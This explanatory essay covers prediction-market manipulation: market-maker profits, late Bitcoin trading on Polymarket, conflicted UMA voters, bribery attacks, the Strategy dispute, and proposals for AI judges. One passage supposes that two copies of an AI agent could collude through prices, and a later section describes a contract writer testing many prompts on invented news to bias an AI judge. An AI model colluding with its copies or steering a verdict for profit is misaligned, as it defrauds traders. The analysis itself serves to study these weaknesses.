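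Someone who plans the scheme from the start must first buy the shares, which drives up their price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, give the formula behind the Manifold markets they studied. An automated market maker holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and the price of YES is *n*/(*n* + *y*). A trader who spends *x* on YES receives

*q* = *x*(*n* + *x* + *y*) / (*n* + *x*)

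shares. If the trader then makes the event certain, each share pays $1, so the profit before paying for the interference is *q* − *x*, which simplifies to *xy*/(*n* + *x*). With 800 YES and 200 NO shares in reserve, the price starts at 20 cents:

| Spent on shares | Shares bought | Price afterwards | Profit before paying to change the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 210 | $0.28 | $160 |
| $200 | 600 | $0.50 | $400 |
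| $600 | 1,200 | $0.80 | $600 |
| $1,800 | 2,520 | $0.96 | $720 |

If the interference costs $400, the trader must spend more than $200 on shares to come out ahead, and if it costs $600, more than $600. At $800 or above, no purchase is profitable, because the profit from the shares can never exceed the market maker's 800 YES shares. Many small markets are safe for this reason. Terminator2 once moved a price from 55% to 92% by selling 100 shares at once, and in a market that thin, few acts would earn a trader more than they cost.

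The ceiling holds only if nobody else trades. In practice, a rise from 20 to 50 cents attracts people who still think the event has a 20% chance and will sell at 50. The trader who controls the event can buy from them too, and they will all lose money.

Controlling an event's outcome is different from moving a contract's price without affecting the event. Rasooly and Rozzi tested price manipulation alone in 817 Manifold markets. They randomly assigned each market to a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet. Other traders partly reversed the changes, but the effects were still visible 60 days later. Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders and activity, and in those where another site offered its own forecast.

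A busy market is therefore better at correcting a false price, but it also pays more to anyone who can change the event. If the market had ten times the reserves, the trader in the table could make almost $8,000, and so could afford a much more expensive way to bring the event about.

### An honest feed and a movable price

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts needed no judgment from a resolver because a program read the starting and final prices from Chainlink, an oracle service. To produce those prices, several firms combined prices from many exchanges, giving more weight to busier ones. Independent operators then took the median of the firms' figures. Chainlink published the median of the operators' reports, so one false report could hardly affect the result.

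A large purchase of Bitcoin could, however, move the combined price. Traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges keep those gaps tiny, so a purchase that raises the price on Binance, the largest exchange, quickly raises the combined price too. Traders who held the contracts could therefore decide their outcome in the last ten seconds.

Dai and colleagues, at Stanford and Singapore Management University, compared trading on Binance before and after the contracts launched on February 12, 2026. Their sample after the launch contains about 16,000 contracts. In the final ten seconds of a contract, the imbalance between buying and selling was about 50% larger than before the launch. This increase was 3.9 times as large in contracts that were near even odds just before the end, where pushing the price was most likely to change the outcome. Within ten seconds of settlement, the price reversed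 about a quarter of its last-moment move in these contracts and a tenth in the others, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

The researchers then looked at the tenth of contracts with the largest late bursts of trading relative to trading earlier in the same five minutes. These came disproportionately at night and on weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price. If a contract was near even and the burst favored the underdog, the underdog won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal contracts. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the burst went against it, compared with 1% in normal contracts.

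Those win rates alone don't prove manipulation, since real news can also cause a burst of trading and overturn a favorite. The reversals are harder to explain without manipulation. Dai and colleagues also consider whether the bursts came from dealers who had sold the contracts and were buying Bitcoin to hedge. Such a dealer has almost nothing to hedge once one side is nearly certain to win, yet the bursts overturned many contracts at that point. A hedging dealer would also buy gradually over the five minutes rather than in a burst.

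A manipulator can profit from moving Bitcoin's price even though these contracts are small, because she can resell the Bitcoin she buys. In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Suppose she buys $1 million of Bitcoin and sells it a little later for 0.02% less. She loses $200 plus fees. If she holds 20,000 shares of the less likely outcome and her purchase raises its chance from 41% to 65%, she gains $4,800 on average from the shares.

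Retail traders paid for most of this, losing $7.6 million in the contracts with large bursts, while professional market makers lost $0.6 million. The accounts that the researchers identified as manipulators roughly broke even in the other contracts, so they were not generally good at predicting Bitcoin's price.

In the paper's model, the possibility of manipulation also does harm in a less obvious way. Bitcoin dealers can see when someone buys "up" shares but not why, so they treat any late purchase of Bitcoin as a possible attempt to push up the price, and they raise their own price by less than they otherwise would. That makes "up" slightly less likely to win for everyone who bought it. A manipulator can offset this by pushing the price, but an ordinary buyer cannot. Bitcoin's price also becomes a poorer guide to what Bitcoin is worth, even though dealers offer better terms.

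One of the two remedies that Dai and colleagues propose is to make the contract last longer. Ordinary trading then has more time to move the price away from its starting level, so a late push decides fewer contracts. Evidence from Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled by the same rule, supports this. At its close, the late imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7%, and the researchers found no effect on the price.

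The other remedy is to settle the contract on an average. If the average covers 60 seconds, a push in the last ten moves the result only a sixth as much. After Polymarket switched to this rule, the bursts largely disappeared, and manipulators do not seem to have adapted by spreading their purchases over the whole minute. Accounts chosen for unusual gains tend to do worse later, so some of the fall in the suspected accounts' profits would have happened anyway, but this does not explain why the bursts faded.

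None of this required corrupting Chainlink, which accurately reported a price that someone had pushed. An honest oracle protects traders from false reports, but it did not keep these traders from losing money when the price itself was manipulated.

### Two traders who also vote

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* analyzes a market in which two traders share control of the outcome. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about something such as a candidate's quality. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and a share pays the average of the two votes. If Bob did not trade, he votes according to his signal.

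An automated market maker starts the price at 0.5 and pays each trader for improving it. Under the simplest of the paper's three payment rules, a trader earns the squared error of the old price minus the squared error of the new one. Once Alice has raised the price, she does best by voting 1, whatever her signal was.

If Alice raises the price to 0.75, Bob can either raise it to 1 and vote 1, so that shares pay 1, or return it to 0.5 and vote 0, so that they pay 0.5. Either way, his new price matches the payout, and he earns the square of its distance from 0.75, which is 0.0625. He would earn more by voting with Alice if she stopped below 0.75, and more by voting against her if she went higher. At 0.9, she would lose 0.16 if he voted against her. So Alice stops at 0.75 and earns 0.1875, Bob votes with her, and the market maker pays them both. They do not need to talk, because Bob can choose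 his vote by looking at the price.

The game has two kinds of equilibrium, depending on how likely Bob is to trade. If he probably won't, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her price is a real forecast. For example, if she is sure he won't trade and thinks there is a 75% chance that his signal is 1, she sets the price at 0.875, the average of her own vote of 1 and his expected vote of 0.75. If he is likely enough to trade, she sets it at 0.75 or 0.25 and invites him to collude. Her price then shows only which signal she thinks he is more likely to have.

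With that same 75% belief, Alice stops forecasting and the market becomes collusive once Bob has more than about a 5% chance of trading. When he does trade, the final price matches the outcome perfectly, even though his vote doesn't depend on his own signal. The market would therefore seem to work very well to anyone who judged it by its accuracy.

The paper acknowledges that its model is a worst case. Alice and Bob have equal power, voting is free, and neither cares about the result except for its effect on their bet. Real congressional staffers have careers and opinions, and one voter in a large election has almost no power. Two copies of an AI agent might come closer to the model, since each could predict the other's reasoning unusually well and neither would necessarily care about the question itself.

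### Which contracts to list

Chen and colleagues conclude that a contract should not be listed if it rewards someone for causing the event. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many contracts, because politicians can influence votes, athletes can lose on purpose, and engineers can delay a software release. These people know more than others partly because of their influence, so excluding them, or the questions they can affect, makes forecasts worse.

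A narrower rule would depend on the cost of interfering. It makes sense to post an emoji to win $500, but not to delay a major product. Where the cost is known, a platform could limit how many shares one trader may hold. In the example where $400 makes a 20% event certain, a limit of 500 shares would remove the profit from interfering. But a platform can enforce such a limit only per account, so an agent with ten accounts could hold 5,000 shares.

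## Polymarket disputes decided by voters who hold positions

In April 2026 Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian, bet $567 on Polymarket that Hezbollah would never agree to a cease-fire. Traders later disagreed about whether a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a cease-fire with Hezbollah. A program can settle a bet on Bitcoin by reading a price, but this question required judgment, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA decided it by vote. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) reports that most of these holders are anonymous and that nothing prevents them from voting on contracts they have bet on.

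People decide these disputes, not AI agents. But their votes and bets are both on public blockchains, so reporters have been able to compare the two in far more cases than the few that AI agents have decided on Manifold.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

UMA's system accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees then has two hours to post a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the contract pays out.

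A first challenge only leads to a new proposal. A second sends the question to the token holders, who argue about it on the chat service Discord for a day or two and then vote. Whoever is wrong loses the bond, half of which goes to the opponent. A trader can therefore force a vote by risking $1,500, even on a contract with millions of dollars at stake.

UMA now lets only approved addresses propose answers for Polymarket markets, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, although Polymarket tells users that anyone can. The first list had 37 addresses, some belonging to employees of Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA. Anyone may still dispute a proposal.

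To vote, people must stake their tokens, or deposit them with the system, and each token counts as one vote. According to UMA's *Voting*, they have 24 hours to submit an encrypted vote and another 24 to reveal it. UMA has raised the threshold for an answer from a simple majority to 65%, and a vote that falls short goes to another round. Trading on the contract continues throughout.

Anyone who votes for the losing answer, or doesn't vote, forfeits 0.1% of their staked tokens to the voters who chose the winning answer.

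### Why voters follow the expected majority

UMA has no independent way to verify what happened, so it defines the correct vote as the majority's vote. Suppose a voter thinks YES has a probability *m* of winning the vote, and the penalty for being on the losing side is the same either way. Voting YES then pays better whenever *m* is above one half. The voter's belief about the event matters only to the extent that it helps predict how others will vote.

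UMA's case for this design draws on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. Two strangers who must meet in New York without agreeing on a time or place might both try Times Square at noon. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* argues that the truth is often the most obvious answer for voters to coordinate on, as long as they can't see one another's answers.

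Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives two more reasons why this should usually work. If someone buys tokens to force through a false answer, others can vote for the true one and collect the attacker's penalties, as long as they expect other voters to do the same. Token holders also want people to trust the system, because the token loses value if Polymarket stops needing it.

Kleros, a blockchain court for many kinds of disputes, relies on the same idea. It draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who stake more, and moves money from jurors who vote with the minority to those who vote with the majority. In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, Hochgürtel objects that people rarely take a dispute to court when the answer is obvious. The cases that reach a vote are therefore the least likely to have an answer that each voter expects the others to choose. Voters may also converge on a mistake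 or a prejudice if they think most others share it.

The objection fits Polymarket well. Only about 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. The truth is presumably obvious enough in the rest, so the platform relies on the theory in the cases where it is weakest.

One dispute concerned a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. In February 2025, voters decided that an apparent agreement didn't count. In March, according to Astral Codex Ten, a group of YES holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooded the discussion with arguments that the February agreement had counted. With two minutes left, an employee posted that the answer should be NO. It was too late for voters to switch, so Polymarket's representatives changed their own opinion to YES. YES won with 99% of the vote, which showed only that nearly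 everyone had guessed the winner. Astral Codex Ten considers this the only real breakdown among the disputes it reviewed, and most of the others honest disagreements over ambiguous rules.

### A bribe that costs almost nothing

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described an attack on such systems called the "P + epsilon" bribe. P is how much more a voter gets for voting with the winning side than with the losing side, and epsilon is a small extra amount. The briber promises to pay P + epsilon to anyone who votes for the false answer and loses.

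Take a contract whose true answer is NO, and suppose that P is $75 and epsilon is $5:

| | NO wins the vote | YES wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Vote NO | $75 | $0 |
| Vote YES without the promise | $0 | $75 |
| Vote YES with the promise | $80 | $75 |

With the briber's promise in place, voting YES pays more whichever side wins. If all the voters see this, they all vote YES and YES wins. The briber then owes nothing, because nobody who voted YES lost.

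Even a failed bribery attempt would be cheap on UMA. If 35% of the staked tokens went to YES and the rest to NO, NO would just reach the 65% threshold. The briber would then have to cover each bribed voter's loss of 0.1% of their stake and a missed reward of about 0.054%. In May 2026, all the UMA tokens in existence were worth roughly $46 million. If every token had been staked and voted, the attempt would have cost about $25,000 plus the small bonuses (epsilons) promised to bribed voters. A month later, traders disputed whether an interim agreement with Iran satisfied a contract on a "permanent" peace deal. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) put the money involved at $345 million.

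UMA's defenders answer that a briber cannot check secret votes. Morgan (2025) writes in *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity* that encryption makes gossip about a vote worthless because nobody sees a running tally. But voters reveal their choices on the second day, which is how reporters could later match votes to bets. A briber could put the money in a smart contract that reads the same records and then pays the voters. On the first day, secrecy does stop voters from copying one another and keeps the briber from knowing how many are accepting the offer.

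The value of the token is a better defence. A voter with 100,000 tokens, worth $51,000 in May, would lose $5,100 if an outrageous verdict cut the price by 10%. However, refusing the bribe only prevents that loss if the voter's vote decides the result. With an epsilon of $5, the bribe is worth taking for anyone whose chance of casting the deciding vote is below about one in a thousand, which will usually include small holders but not the largest ones. A few large holders therefore provide some protection against this bribe, though they can also more easily agree on a verdict among themselves.

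### How many voters had money on the result

A voter who holds shares in the disputed market has a reason to vote for one side even if no one bribes them. Reporters at three publications looked for such voters in spring 2026.

For the Barron's article *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain records for a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA voters had resolved over four months. In 36 of the 50, some voters had live bets on the contract. In every case they voted for the side they had bet on.

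Osipovich and Kessler's investigation for The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that at least one voter had a direct financial stake in about one in five disputes. ReadOn's *Strange Judges* (2026) puts the number of such disputes at more than 300. The ten largest wallets cast over half the votes in most disputes.

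Bloomberg's Nicole and Pogkas found in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* that nine wallets had cast about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket contracts over three years. They also found that the number of disputes was growing. According to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, UMA voters settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume in April 2026, up from 79 contracts six months earlier.

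Under the 65% rule, nine wallets with half the votes could block any answer if they acted together, but they would need another 15% of the votes to impose one. They might get these easily, since the other voters are trying to guess how the majority will vote. But one wallet can vote on behalf of many people. UMA.rocks, which casts around 8% of the votes, pools the tokens of many holders and lets a committee decide how to vote.

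The Barron's figure of 72% and the Journal's 20% measure nearly the same thing, and chance can't explain the gap. Barron's found 36 cases in a random sample of 50, which implies a true share of roughly 58% to 83%. The two newspapers also seem to have studied the same kind of dispute. If 300-odd disputes were a fifth of the Journal's total, the total was about 1,500, not far from the nearly 2,000 contracts that Bloomberg counted in a year. More likely causes are that Barron's studied a more recent period and that the two newspapers matched voting wallets to betting accounts differently.

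Small differences in how voters are matched to bets can change the results a lot, because a dispute is counted if even one voter has a bet. Suppose 200 people vote on each dispute. If a reporter can trace bets to 0.11% of voters, 20% of disputes will include at least one such voter. At 0.64%, 72% will. Both newspapers could also have missed people who bet from a separate wallet.

### What a matching vote proves

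Someone who believes the answer is YES will both buy YES and vote YES. The perfect match between bets and votes in the Barron's sample is therefore what one would expect from either honest voters with strong opinions or dishonest ones. Distinguishing bias from belief would require changing what a resolver holds and checking whether the verdict changes.

In Devor's main example, Polymarket offered a contract on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. People traded about $12 million of it. Two weeks into the Iran war, a reporter asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war, and he said, "I have". Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. Two voters who held NO shares voted NO, but a reasonable person with no shares could have done the same, so it is hard to tell whether their shares influenced them. Polymarket then announced that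 credible reports did not agree that Trump and Xi had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and NO won.

The same dispute suggests another way to profit from a vote. On March 29, with no fresh news, the price of YES climbed to 96.5 cents, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the votes announced on Discord that they had voted for YES. Anyone who knew about the message beforehand could have bought YES and sold after the rise. Buying 10,000 shares at 50 cents and selling them at 90 would have made $4,000, even though YES lost. Nothing in Devor's article suggests that this voter did so, but a reporter who looked only for live bets at the time of the vote would miss such a trade because the shares would already have been sold.

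### The case for voters with a stake

UMA.rocks removed a committee member known as Scout after allegations of market manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted that he regularly voted on contracts he had bet on. He defended the practice, saying the choice is between traders with a conflict of interest and "morons with no conflict of interest". He said people without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

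The pay makes his claim about research plausible. UMA advertises a return of about 17% a year on staked tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens, worth $5,100 in May, would earn about $870 a year. PolymarketGuide's *Solo Voting vs. Voting Pools* warns that voters must take part every day, usually in at least four disputes. At four disputes a day, they would earn about 60 cents per dispute, which seems too little to justify even five minutes of work on each.

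Abstaining is expensive, even for a voter who knows nothing about a question. A voter who missed four votes a day for a year would lose about three quarters of their stake, before counting the return on it. It therefore makes sense for uninformed voters to find out how others are leaning. UMA's *Voter Guide* warns that commenters may be arguing for their own profit, then recommends checking the market odds. But traders set those odds partly by guessing how the voters will rule, so voters and traders can end up copying each other.

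Scout's argument is weaker on what traders do with their research. The hope of profit gives people a good reason to study a question before they bet, but afterward it gives them a reason to look for arguments on their own side. A system could instead pay voters more for each dispute and give them fewer to decide. AI models also now make it easier for someone with no bet to search the evidence carefully.

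Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes were too small to matter and "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If he is right, the bettors' own tokens didn't decide any of the contracts in the sample, but that leaves out any influence the bettors had on people who follow them. The voter who announced a YES on the Trump–Xi contract had a tenth of the votes and apparently moved the price by much more than that.

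Polymarket replied that the penalty discourages people from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever they have bet. The penalty is too small to do that. A voter with 100,000 tokens loses $51 for being in the minority. If the same voter holds 10,000 shares, which pay $10,000 if they win, voting for that outcome is worth the penalty if it raises the chance of winning by about half a percentage point. If the biased voters win, the honest minority pays the penalty instead.

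Even a fair verdict may not satisfy the losing traders if the voters held positions in the market. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* argues that the appearance of a conflict of interest is enough to undermine trust, and proposes replacing the voters with AI judges.

### Strategy's sale of 32 bitcoins

The outcome of the best-known dispute of 2026 depended more on a note from Polymarket than on the voters' bets. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a huge amount of bitcoin, and its chairman, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. A Polymarket contract let traders bet on whether the company would sell any by May 31, 2026. Between May 26 and May 31, it sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million, its first sale since 2022. It disclosed the sale on June 1 in a filing with the US securities regulator.

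According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), someone had proposed NO before people noticed the filing. A trader disputed that proposal, the second proposal was also NO, and another dispute sent the question to a vote. On June 1, Polymarket added a note to the contract: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." NO then won with 98.6% of the votes, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

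Traders who had bought YES said the note changed the rules. One said he had lost $500,000 because Polymarket kept the contract open on June 1, when the filing was already public. Another had paid about $35,000 for 49,696 shares, or 70 cents each. YES cost 12 cents by the time The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) appeared, before the vote.

The traders have the better argument, though Polymarket's reading has some merit. Every contract needs a date after which new evidence no longer counts, because otherwise nobody could ever safely declare NO. But that date need not be the deadline for the event itself. According to Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote*, the contract asked about a sale, and its rules named Strategy's own disclosures among the main sources. A company can disclose a sale made on the last day only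 on that day or later, and the filing appeared before the vote. Polymarket's own policy also forbids notes that change the "fundamental intent" of a question, and this note turned a contract about a sale into one about the announcement of a sale.

Once Polymarket had published its note, even a voter who was sure that YES was right could expect NO to win and would lose tokens by opposing it, so the 98.6% vote does not show that voters believed NO was right. Some may also have felt bound by the rules as they then stood, which is what the trader who lost $500,000 argued. In either case, Polymarket, which wrote the contract, had in effect decided the outcome. There is no evidence that Polymarket held a position, but if it had, even voters with no stake of their own would not have been a safeguard.

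Press reports give different trading volumes for this contract. The Defiant reports more than $60 million, Yellow's *Did Polymarket Get It Wrong?* (2026) more than $80 million, and Blockport roughly $150 million, all before the vote ended. Trading continued during the dispute, which could explain the rise from $60 million to $80 million. The largest figure may include the related contracts on a sale by June 30 or December 31, which had resolved YES without dispute. Volume overstates what people stood to lose because it counts a share each time it changes hands.

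On July 3 two YES holders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in a New York state court. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

### Changes since June 2026

Coplan had called the resolution process "messy" in March and promised improvements. After the Strategy dispute, the investment firm Galaxy proposed that platforms finalize the criteria when a contract opens and settle verifiable events automatically. Polymarket already settled its short-term Bitcoin contracts automatically.

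In November 2026, Polymarket still described the same procedure for other contracts on its international platform, with a bond of about $750, two disputes and a vote of token holders. It could also still add notes after trading had begun. Its US platform does not use UMA. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, a security review, covers new software that connects Polymarket's second-generation contracts to UMA. The software lets someone pause a contract before anyone proposes an answer, but it keeps the system of proposals and disputes.

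Polymarket's description of the procedure contains no rule against voting on a contract the voter has bet on. Voters could evade such a rule by betting from a new wallet. Reporters found the conflicts because many voters had bet and voted from the same wallet.

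## AI models as judges fixed before trading begins

UMA's voters can bet on the contracts they decide. In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed replacing them with a language model that traders could inspect in advance. Under his plan, described in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the creator of a contract chooses a specific dated version of a model and writes its prompt, the instructions it follows. A blockchain records both, so nobody can change them later. Traders can read the prompt, see which sources the model will consult and decline to trade if they dislike the arrangement. After the deadline, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer decides who gets the money.

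### What a fixed judge would change

Hall's main argument is that the judge has nothing to gain. A model owns no shares or UMA tokens and has no use for a bribe. Fixing the prompt would also prevent late changes to the rules, like the note Polymarket added in the Strategy dispute. To change a verdict, an attacker would have to corrupt the sources the model reads, or get misleading text into its training data long before the contract existed. Hall concedes that models make mistakes, but thinks the judge only has to be predictable, because traders can price in its known quirks. AI judges are also cheap. According to Kota, UMA's existing AI resolver costs about half a cent per question.

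But a fixed judge would not have prevented all the disputes Hall uses to argue for one. One contract on the end of a US government shutdown relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't show the change until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A model with the same instructions would have ruled against them too. The rules for a contract on Venezuela's 2024 election mentioned both official information and credible reporting, which pointed to different winners. Chaos Labs' *Edge Proofs*, a pitch for AI oracles, acknowledges that these rules also left AI models uncertain.

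The proposal fits Hall's example of President Zelensky's clothes better. Traders bet more than $200 million on whether he would wear a suit. UMA's voters ruled that he hadn't, although the BBC and others had called his outfit a suit. A model might have given the same answer, but nobody could have suspected it of holding NO shares.

Hall works with the research lab of the venture capital firm a16z. The firm's crypto arm led funding rounds in 2023 and 2025 for Gensyn, which runs AI-settled markets, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026).

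### An AI verdict that voters can overturn

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes keeping token holders as voters but having a model answer first. Anyone can dispute the model's verdict, but voters need a large supermajority to overturn it. The required supermajority depends on how often the model is wrong.

Suppose the model errs with probability ε, and it takes a share α of the votes to overturn its verdict. If the model is right, someone who wants the wrong outcome must control α of the votes. If the model is wrong, they need only 1 − α to block the correction, even if every other voter is honest. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of

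(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα.

Each expression is the probability of one of these situations times the share of votes the attacker doesn't need. A higher threshold lowers the first expression and raises the second, so the best threshold makes them equal, at α = 1 − ε. For a model that errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is just under 0.05.

This works only if bets cannot influence the first answer. On UMA, the person who proposes an answer may hold shares, so Gensyn assumes that an attacker can make the first answer as unreliable as they like. Under that assumption, no threshold brings the vulnerability below 0.5. Gensyn points out that even a judge that knows nothing about the question would be an improvement in one respect, because its answer wouldn't depend on who had bet.

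However, a 95% threshold lets anyone with just over 5% of the votes block a correction when the model is wrong. UMA.rocks, with around 8% of UMA's votes, could do so alone.

### Accuracy on Kalshi's questions

Kota tested AI judges on 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed in May 2025 or later. The judges were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in its text and GPT-4o in its tables. For each question, all three received the same packet of up to ten web sources, published no later than a day after the market resolved.

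Individually, the three models were right 81% to 82% of the time, while always answering NO would have scored 59%. A majority vote of the three scored 82.9%, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence scored 83.4%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached about 91%, but the models tended to get the same questions wrong.

In another version, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before voting. This version scored only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers. The paper's figures don't support that explanation, since only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The models were already doing worse before the debate. When all three agreed at the outset, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without debate.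 Kota used separate prompts for the debate, so the wording may have caused part of the difference.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would almost certainly score higher. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge handles ambiguous contracts, because so few contracts are ambiguous. On Polymarket, a judge that got every disputed contract wrong and everything else right would still be 99.7% accurate.

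The 211 harder questions in Kota's sample, where the models disagreed, give a better idea of how models handle ambiguity. The majority was right on 58% of them. Some were probably clear but poorly documented, so the figure isn't a direct measure of performance on ambiguous questions. Kota also counted an answer as correct if it matched Kalshi's ruling, so when either ruling was defensible, the score measured how well the models predicted the decisions of Kalshi's staff.

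Kota's examples of failure suggest a bias that a trader could exploit. One contract asked whether a new law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House bill and over $200 billion more in the Senate's, but none reported that a bill had become law. All three models ruled NO, but the correct answer was YES. They also ruled NO on whether Glen Powell would host Saturday Night Live, because the articles they received didn't mention him. In all four examples that don't involve debate, the models ruled NO when the correct answer was YES. Four examples are too few to establish a general tendency, but if a judge does treat missing evidence as a NO, traders can profit by buying NO on events that are barely documented online.

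Gensyn suggests using the model's confidence to set the share of votes needed to overturn each verdict. Kota's results cast doubt on this. On 46 questions, the models disagreed even though their average confidence was about 91% or higher, and the majority was right only 57% of the time. Under Gensyn's formula, 57% of the votes should have been enough to overturn those verdicts, but using the models' confidence would have required more than 90%.

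Kota would let AI settle a contract only when all three models agree and are confident. This rule covered 47% of the questions with 97.9% accuracy and left the rest to people. The rule would save a lot of work, but people would still decide most of the ambiguous cases, where a resolver with a bet on the outcome can do the most harm.

### Agreement with UMA

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, looked only at disputed contracts. They asked five models with web access to decide 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that had since resolved. Each model decided each contract three times, and they took its majority answer as its verdict.

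| Model | Verdict matched the final outcome | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The best of these figures are impressive for disputed cases, but the test was easier than it sounds. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but searches may still have returned later articles. They also included contracts disputed only once, some of which probably never reached a vote. Some disputes object only that a proposal came too early, and a model can usually settle those by checking the date.

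A model can also agree with UMA and be wrong. Suppose UMA ruled wrongly in 10% of cases, and a model agreed with it 90% of the time. The model could have been right every time, if it disagreed exactly where UMA was wrong, or only 80% of the time, if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes and added its own. The study can't distinguish these possibilities without an independent judgment of each case.

A model may also agree with UMA because both are following the market. Kota writes that UMA's AI resolver checks the quality of its answers by comparing them with Polymarket's current prices. A trader who pushed up the price of YES could therefore influence the judge, which defeats the purpose of using a judge with no stake in the outcome.

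### A writer who tries many prompts

Even if the model has no stake, the person who chooses its prompt may have one. Suppose the writer of a contract plans to buy YES and can foresee how the event might end ambiguously. The writer makes up some news articles about that ending and privately tests how the model rules on them under different prompts. If each of 20 prompts produces a YES with independent probability 0.3, the chance that at least one does is

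1 − 0.7²⁰ = 0.9992.

The writer records that prompt on the blockchain and buys YES.

In practice, the rulings would be correlated, because a model that reads the evidence one way under one prompt will often read it the same way under another. Suppose that in 60% of cases the prompt's wording makes no difference, and the model rules YES in 30% of those. In the other 40%, the rulings are independent, as before. The chance of finding a prompt that gives YES is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9992, or about 58%, which is still almost twice the 30% chance with a prompt chosen at random.

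The writer can make as much money this way as a dishonest human resolver. In the earlier example, where a fifth of cases ended ambiguously, a prompt that always gives YES in those cases would earn the writer the same $100 on 1,000 shares. The writer doesn't have to do anything suspicious at the deadline, since the model and prompt are the ones on the blockchain.

Hall's later research shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. For Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, Hall's team had GPT-4.1 grade the rules of prediction market contracts for clarity. It graded rules that relied on credible reporting too leniently until the team told it to grade each contract by the weakest source its rules allowed. The team changed its prompt to make the grades more accurate, but a contract's writer could adjust a judge's prompt in the same way to get rulings that profit the writer.

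The best reply is that traders can test the prompt too. A human resolver's bias may stay hidden until the ruling, but anyone can run a public model on invented cases beforehand. Suppose a prompt gives YES in 70% of ambiguous cases instead of 50%, and the writer therefore expects to make $40 on 1,000 shares. About 40 tests would usually reveal the bias, for a total of 20 cents at half a cent each. Traders could then raise the price of YES until the writer had nothing to gain. But they would first have to think of the ambiguous ending the writer had in mind, and small contracts might not attract anyone willing to try.

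Gensyn's design is vulnerable to the same trick. Gensyn calls a verdict credibly neutral if it depends only on the facts and the evidence, not on who holds which shares. Fixing the prompt stops later bets from affecting the verdict, but a writer can still choose the prompt and the bet together.

Hall and Gensyn both favor standard prompts, though mainly for other reasons. These would help, but a writer could still try 20 versions of the contract's own criteria and keep the one that suits them best. AI can help with that search. Hall's team used grades from GPT-4.1 to train a program that was right about three times out of four when picking which of two contracts had been disputed. That result may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4.1 might have remembered some of the disputes. When Wen and colleagues gave models twelve examples and asked them directly, the best accuracy was 57%, where guessing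 would give 50%. A dishonest writer could use a program like Hall's to find vague contracts, though a platform could also use it to reject them.

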